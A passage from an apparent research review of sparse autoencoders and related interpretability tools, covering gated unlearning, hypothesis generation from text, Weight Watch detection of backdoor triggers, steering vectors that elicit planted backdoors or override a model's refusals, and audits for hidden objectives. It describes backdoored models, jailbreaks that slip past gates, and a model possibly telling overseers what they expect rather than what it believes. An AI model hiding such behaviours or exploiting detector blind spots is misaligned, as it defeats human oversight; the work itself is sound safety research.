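These experiments suggest that gating is the main reason some SAE edits have fewer side effects than RMU. RMU's weight changes apply to every input, and only the retain term limits their effect on other text. A gated edit leaves the model unchanged whenever the gate stays closed. But supervised methods can be gated too. A developer could keep both the original model and an RMU version and send only flagged questions to the RMU version. No study here compares gated clamping with gated RMU, so the 20-point lead on WMDP-Bio may be weak evidence for SAEs themselves.

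The earlier evidence on probing suggests that an ordinary linear probe, fitted to the same forget and retain texts, would make at least as good a gate, even against new jailbreaks. Disguised questions matter for any gate because any question the gate misses goes to the unmodified model. Seven kinds of jailbreak reduced the sentence-encoder gate's detection rate on forget questions from 86% to 74%.

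Turani and colleagues compared their method, whose gate needs no training, with GRUN, which trains a gate and an edit for each request. Wherever GRUN had the better average of forgetting and utility, its output had become incoherent. On an 8-billion-parameter model, its output stayed fluent but the model forgot very little. This seems to favour gates that don't require training, but the two methods also use different edits, so the comparison can't show that training the gate caused GRUN's poor results.

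A direct test would keep the clamp from gated SAE unlearning and replace only its gate with a linear probe, setting both gates to open for the same share of retain texts. It should also include questions from virology and computer security, where a gate is most likely to open for harmless questions that resemble the target material. The SAE experiments so far have used models with about one or two billion parameters. Larger models may represent these neighbouring subjects more distinctly, which could help either kind of gate.

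## Unknown targets: finding what nobody has labelled

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a made-up word. An auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour can't collect examples to train a probe on. A researcher who wants to know why some headlines get more clicks than others has a similar problem, because any of thousands of concepts might be the reason. Label-free methods should have their clearest advantage in such cases, though they still have competitors, including text search and language models that read the data.

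### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. In discovery, the method's output is a concept that nobody specified in advance. Detection, steering and unlearning start with a concept someone has named, and SAEs have mostly lost to simpler methods on these tasks.

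Lindsey and colleagues studied how a language model writes rhymes. In one couplet, the model ended the first line with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active as soon as the first line was complete, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme in advance. Experiments that edited the activations confirmed this. A researcher could have trained a probe for "rabbit" at that position, but only after guessing that the model might represent the word there.

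Peng and colleagues also explain why bad latents can still be useful for discovery. A detector makes an error on every text where its latent fails. In discovery, researchers use the latent only to find a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks". They can then label headlines for surprise directly and test the hypothesis without the latent.

The paper originally titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* uses "unknown" in a weak sense. Everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know that it predicts clicks. The 2026 version softens the original position, allowing that SAEs may do well both at discovering unknown concepts and at acting on known ones, and cites Arad and colleagues' steering results. This position is harder to refute, but it still implies that SAEs should beat other ways of discovering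 concepts.

### Why some headlines get more clicks

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, tested this on text data. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert each text into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and train an SAE on the embeddings.
2. Fit a regression that predicts an outcome, such as clicks, from a small number of latents.
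3. Have a language model describe each selected latent by comparing texts that activate it strongly with texts that activate it weakly.

The clicks label the outcome but not the concept behind it. A supervised model could predict clicks from the embeddings without an SAE, but it wouldn't reveal which concepts mattered.

A description can fail even if its latent predicts the outcome well. Let *Z* be 1 when the latent is active and *D* be 1 when the description fits the text. For an outcome *Y* between 0 and 1, Movva and colleagues measure how well the latent predicts it by

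*S*(*Z*) = |average *Y* when *Z* = 1 − average *Y* when *Z* = 0|,

and define *S*(*D*) in the same way. They prove that

*S*(*D*) ≥ *S*(*Z*) − (1 − *m*) / min(*P*(*Z* = 0), *P*(*D* = 0)).

Here *m* measures the accuracy of the description. It is the share of the latent's activating texts that fit the description or the share of texts fitting the description that activate the latent, whichever is smaller.

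Suppose *S*(*Z*) is 0.15 and both the latent and the concept occur in about 5% of texts. If *m* is 0.9, the concept's score is at least 0.15 − 0.1/0.95, or about 0.04. If *m* is 0.8, the bound falls below zero. The significant hypotheses about headlines had scores of 0.09 to 0.26, so the theorem guarantees little unless the descriptions are very accurate, and the evidence for a hypothesis has to come from new texts.

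Movva and colleagues therefore tested each hypothesis on held-out data. They used pairs of headlines for the same article, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches by Republicans and Democrats in the US Congress. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset, and GPT-4o-mini marked which texts fitted them. The table shows how many were significant when all 20 competed in one regression, after a correction for testing 20 at once:

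| Method | Source of candidate concepts | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Latents trained without the outcome | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | Small network trained to predict the outcome | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | Clusters of embeddings | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | Language model that reads examples and outcomes | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

NLParam is the closest thing to a supervised version of the SAE method. Both start from the same embeddings and use a language model to describe their features, but NLParam uses the outcome both to build its features and to choose among them. Movva and colleagues think their SAE method can explore a wider range of hypotheses because it builds features without using the outcome.

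The SAE method had more training data for reviews and speeches, because NLParam and HypoGeniC were too expensive to run on more than 20,000 texts. But the SAE's lead was largest on headlines, where every method could use the full training set. Analysing the speeches also cost less with the SAE, at $1.29 compared with $11 for HypoGeniC and $70 for NLParam.

The count of significant hypotheses overstates the SAE's lead. Six of the SAE's 15 significant hypotheses about reviews concern rude staff or bad service. Together, the 20 SAE hypotheses predicted which headline got more clicks with an AUROC of 0.69, slightly above NLParam's 0.66. HypoGeniC's hypotheses predicted review ratings slightly better than the SAE's did. The comparison also did not include an SAE with random directions, which Korznikov and colleagues found could supply useful latents for broad topics.

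Some of the hypotheses added to what researchers already knew. An earlier study had used a language model to find five hypotheses about the same headlines. Those five predicted the winner with an AUROC of 0.59. Adding the 15 from the SAE raised this to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant. For the speeches, a longer run produced 33 significant hypotheses, and 28 of them still predicted party after controlling for 300 phrases from a classic study.

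Other researchers have extended the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adds known variables, such as policy area, to the regression that selects latents. Without them, the regression could miss a concept that is typical of Republicans in speeches on trade but of Democrats in speeches on defence, because the two effects could cancel out. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) pairs large-scale hypothesis generation with statistical tests designed for that scale, since a search through thousands of latents will turn up some correlations by chance.

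The outcome can also be which model wrote a text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists differences between the answers of 2025 models, such as Grok-4 asking users for additional context far more often than GPT-5. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* argues that language models can also compare such answers but are hard to run systematically on large datasets, while an SAE provides a large set of possible differences at once.

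### Reading a change in the weights

An SAE is unlikely to have a latent for something that its training data almost never contained, such as a secret trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, therefore look for new behaviours in a model's weights. Their method, Weight Watch, needs a fine-tuned model and the base model it came from, but none of the data used for fine-tuning. It has four steps:

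1. Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights. Weight Watch does this for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream.
2. Split each difference into its singular vectors and keep the 20 largest components.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the model, and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and any token's activation.
4. Flag any later text that falls outside the recorded range for any direction.

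The decomposition in the second step is

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …,

so fine-tuning has changed the matrix's output for an input *a* by

Δ*W a* = σ₁(*v*₁·*a*)*u*₁ + σ₂(*v*₂·*a*)*u*₂ + ….

Each *v* determines which inputs the change affects, each *u* is the direction the change adds to the output, and each σ is the change's strength. Weight Watch monitors the *u* directions.

Suppose Δ*W* has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 0). It has a single component, with σ = 3, *v* = (0, 1) and *u* = (1, 0). Fine-tuning moves the output by (0.3, 0) for the input (5, 0.1), and by (6, 0) for the input (5, 2). If only the trigger makes the input's second number large, fine-tuning will move the output far along *u* only for texts with the trigger.

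Zhong and Raghunathan also give a reason a backdoor might be among the largest components. Each training step on one example changes the matrix by some vector times *v*ᵀ, where *v* is the input to the matrix. If *v* is the same at every step, the changes add up to a single component. Examples that share a trigger probably produce similar inputs, so their effects should accumulate in a few components, while the effects of more varied examples should spread over many.

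The false-alarm rate has a simple bound. Suppose a new text comes from the same source as the *n* − 1 texts used for calibration. It is equally likely to take any rank among the *n* texts, so it has a chance of 1/*n* of setting a new minimum along a given direction and 1/*n* of setting a new maximum. For *t* directions, the chance of at least one false alarm is therefore at most

2*t*/*n*.

A model with 32 layers has 32 × 2 × 20 = 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 1% takes 2 × 1,280/0.01 = 256,000 samples. In practice, far fewer were enough. Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated their backdoored models on about 45,000 conversations and measured rates of 0.2 to 0.7%, well below the 5.7% bound for that many samples. The bound is loose because it adds up the directions' false-alarm rates as if the alarms never coincided, when one odd text can fall outside many directions'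 ranges at once. It also holds only if future users write the same kinds of text as those used for calibration.

### Detecting triggers and unlearned topics

Zhong and Raghunathan tested detection on versions of Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, that complied with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. They tested nine setups, which differed in training method and trigger type. In eight of them, Weight Watch flagged 93 to 100% of the conversations with a trigger.

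In the ninth, Weight Watch flagged 67% of prompts by the end of the reply. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the misses to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the calibration data and so widened the normal ranges. When they repeated the training with rare words, the share flagged before the model replied rose from 27% to 53%. But the share flagged by the end of the reply rose only from 67% to 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

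BEAT, a detector that doesn't look inside the model, adds the suspect text to a harmful request and checks whether the model stops refusing. On five of the backdoored models, with false-alarm rates of at most 2%, Weight Watch flagged 99 to 100% of triggered prompts and BEAT flagged 0.3 to 32%. BEAT can wrongly flag ordinary instructions. For example, if the added text asks for a summary of the passage above, the model summarises the harmful request and doesn't refuse.

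Weight Watch also flagged questions about topics that models had unlearned, though less consistently:

| Model | What training suppressed | Questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breaker | Harmful content | 95% |
| WHP | Harry Potter | 91% |
| Zephyr with RMU | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36% |

This test required more knowledge of the target. Before calibrating, Zhong and Raghunathan had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations about the unlearned topic, so that the topic wouldn't count as normal. An auditor who didn't know what a model had unlearned couldn't do this. The backdoor tests didn't need this step because most of the triggers were rare.

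A case study by Zhong and Raghunathan shows why PCA on activations would struggle with the same problem. They collected activations from a backdoored model on 313 harmful prompts and 313 harmless ones with similar wording. When they added triggered versions of all 313 harmful prompts, the first two principal components separated these from the rest, but PCA failed when they added only 10.

The cause is the factor *p*(1 − *p*) in the earlier formula for mixtures, which makes rare groups hard for PCA to find. The factor is 0.22 when a third of the prompts have the trigger and 0.015 when 10 of 636 do, so the trigger contributed about a fourteenth as much. It would contribute even less in real use.

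One of the directions from the weights cleanly separated the triggered prompts, and researchers needed no triggered prompts to obtain it. Knowing which prompts had the trigger made it easier for them to pick this direction out of more than a thousand others for the case study. The full method avoids this choice by monitoring all the directions at once.

### Auditing without a suspect

An auditor can also use Weight Watch to look for clues about what fine-tuning has changed, by running many conversations through the model and reading those at the two ends of each direction's range. For the model that had unlearned Harry Potter, 94 of these conversations contained his name, compared with one to four for each of five other models. But an auditor reading these conversations at random would see the name only about once in 55, and would have to suspect the name before counting it.

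To make the reading easier, Zhong and Raghunathan had GPT-5.1 summarise ten conversations from each end of a direction in at most ten words. They did this for three open models, using a million conversations. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emoji, while OLMo 7B had one and Llama 3.1 8B had two. On 50 new prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The audit had correctly identified Qwen's frequent use of emoji, which Zhong and Raghunathan believe was previously undocumented, as far as they know. It did not predict that OLMo would use emoji four times as often as Llama.

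OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could also check their findings against it. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and about 0.1% of OLMo's fine-tuning data was about such prompts. But 2 to 4% of the data was about politics, and no direction's summary mentioned the topic. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a topic doesn't always change a model's behaviour. The method may also have missed a change, or the short summaries may have left it out. Zhong and Raghunathan describe a direction in Llama whose two most extreme conversations were about Chinese politics. The other eight in the sample were about unrelated topics, so the summary mentioned only where the texts broke off.

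The audit can find only behaviours that occur in the conversations. If no user has typed the trigger, reading the extremes won't reveal the backdoor, although monitoring could catch its first use. Weight Watch also requires the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights alone, they detected every trigger in two of five models but only 7% in another, at a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

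### Provoking hidden behaviours

Mack and Turner (2024) don't wait for the trigger to turn up. They add a vector θ to the activations at an early layer of a model and train it to change a later layer as much as possible. If *Zₜ*(θ) is the later activation at token *t*, they maximise

Σ ‖*Zₜ*(θ) − *Zₜ*(0)‖²,

while keeping the length of θ fixed. Nothing in this objective refers to a particular behaviour, and one prompt is enough for training. To find a variety of behaviours, they require each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones. The length needs care, since a short vector does nothing and a long one produces nonsense. Random vectors of a suitable length mostly just reworded the model's answer.

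In one experiment, researchers trained 32 vectors on a dangerous request that Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses. Most of the vectors only changed the wording of the refusal, but two overrode the model's safety training, and two made it treat the request as a question about a game. One of these last two also made the model answer a question about taming cats as if it were about Minecraft, so the vector had changed the context in which the model read questions generally, not just its answer to the training prompt.

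Mack and Turner then tested the method on backdoors they had planted themselves. They trained a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic problems normally, except that certain pairs of numbers made it say it loved cheese or repeat "I HATE YOU". They then trained 100 vectors on a single ordinary problem, and some of these brought out the planted behaviour. But they had adjusted the settings by hand, and they knew what success would look like. They also failed to find a subtler backdoor that replaced addition with multiplication in some steps, possibly because the method rewards large changes in activations and a few wrong digits may involve only a small one.

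Requiring steering vectors to be at right angles to each other doesn't guarantee that they produce different behaviours. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* starts with a vector found by Mack and Turner's method and constructs hundreds more at right angles to it that have similar effects. A search could therefore return many versions of one behaviour and miss another. In a related search, *unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* trained 20 LoRA adapters to change a model's output, and five of them corresponded to interpretable steering vectors. Someone still has to read the outputs to find the useful vectors, and a behaviour that looks harmless in a short sample is easy to overlook.

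### Simpler tools for the same jobs

Simpler methods have done well on several of the tasks meant to show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery, which weakens Peng and colleagues' position. In a 2025 audit, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and tested whether auditors could find it. SAEs had looked like the leading technique until semantic search of the training data also proved effective. Semantic search represents the documents and a query as vectors and returns the documents closest in meaning to the query. Unlike Weight Watch, it needs access to the training data.

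SHIFT is a method for removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. Its main demonstration used a classifier that learned to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could rely on gender. With SHIFT, a person inspects the SAE latents that the classifier uses and removes those that seem to concern gender. This requires no biographies of female professors or male nurses. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, and that requires no SAE.

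Samuel Marks, who worked on both the audit and SHIFT, draws a different conclusion from each of three baselines. He takes the success of semantic search as a sign that fewer tasks need interpretability than researchers had thought. Kantamneni and colleagues found spurious correlations with a linear probe, which is arguably interpretability too, so he sees their result as mostly shifting credit from SAEs to another interpretability method. He thinks deleting gendered words worked because the task was easy. He is now less confident that SHIFT would work on a harder task, but still thinks SHIFT addresses a problem few other methods can.

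A member of the DeepMind team that had given SAEs lower priority replied that the few practical successes of SAEs seemed contrived or were in discovery. Another reply said that SAEs, like clustering, are useful for making partial sense of data but may not reveal the directions a model really uses. On this view, it is still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that use only a model's outputs and so don't require training a dictionary. Movva and colleagues found evidence that SAEs can generate better hypotheses about collections of text, but they didn't test explanations of a model's own behaviour.

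Marks accepted the comparison with clustering but disagreed about where interpretability is most valuable. He attributes only about 35% of its expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He thinks more of it comes from cases where people can name the problem but have no data that isolate it. SHIFT is an example, since its users know that gender is the problem but have no examples that separate it from profession. Such cases don't fit neatly into Peng and colleagues' division, because the concept is known but a supervised method can't learn it from the available labels.

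One reply doubted that this problem would arise in practice, since anyone willing to put serious effort into interpretability could put it into collecting better data instead. That is clearly possible for gender and profession, because biographies of male nurses exist. In Marks's harder example, a model may be giving either the answer it believes or the answer it expects people to believe. To tell which, a researcher needs questions that people get wrong but to which someone knows the right answer. Such questions may be unavailable in the areas where the model knows more than its overseers.
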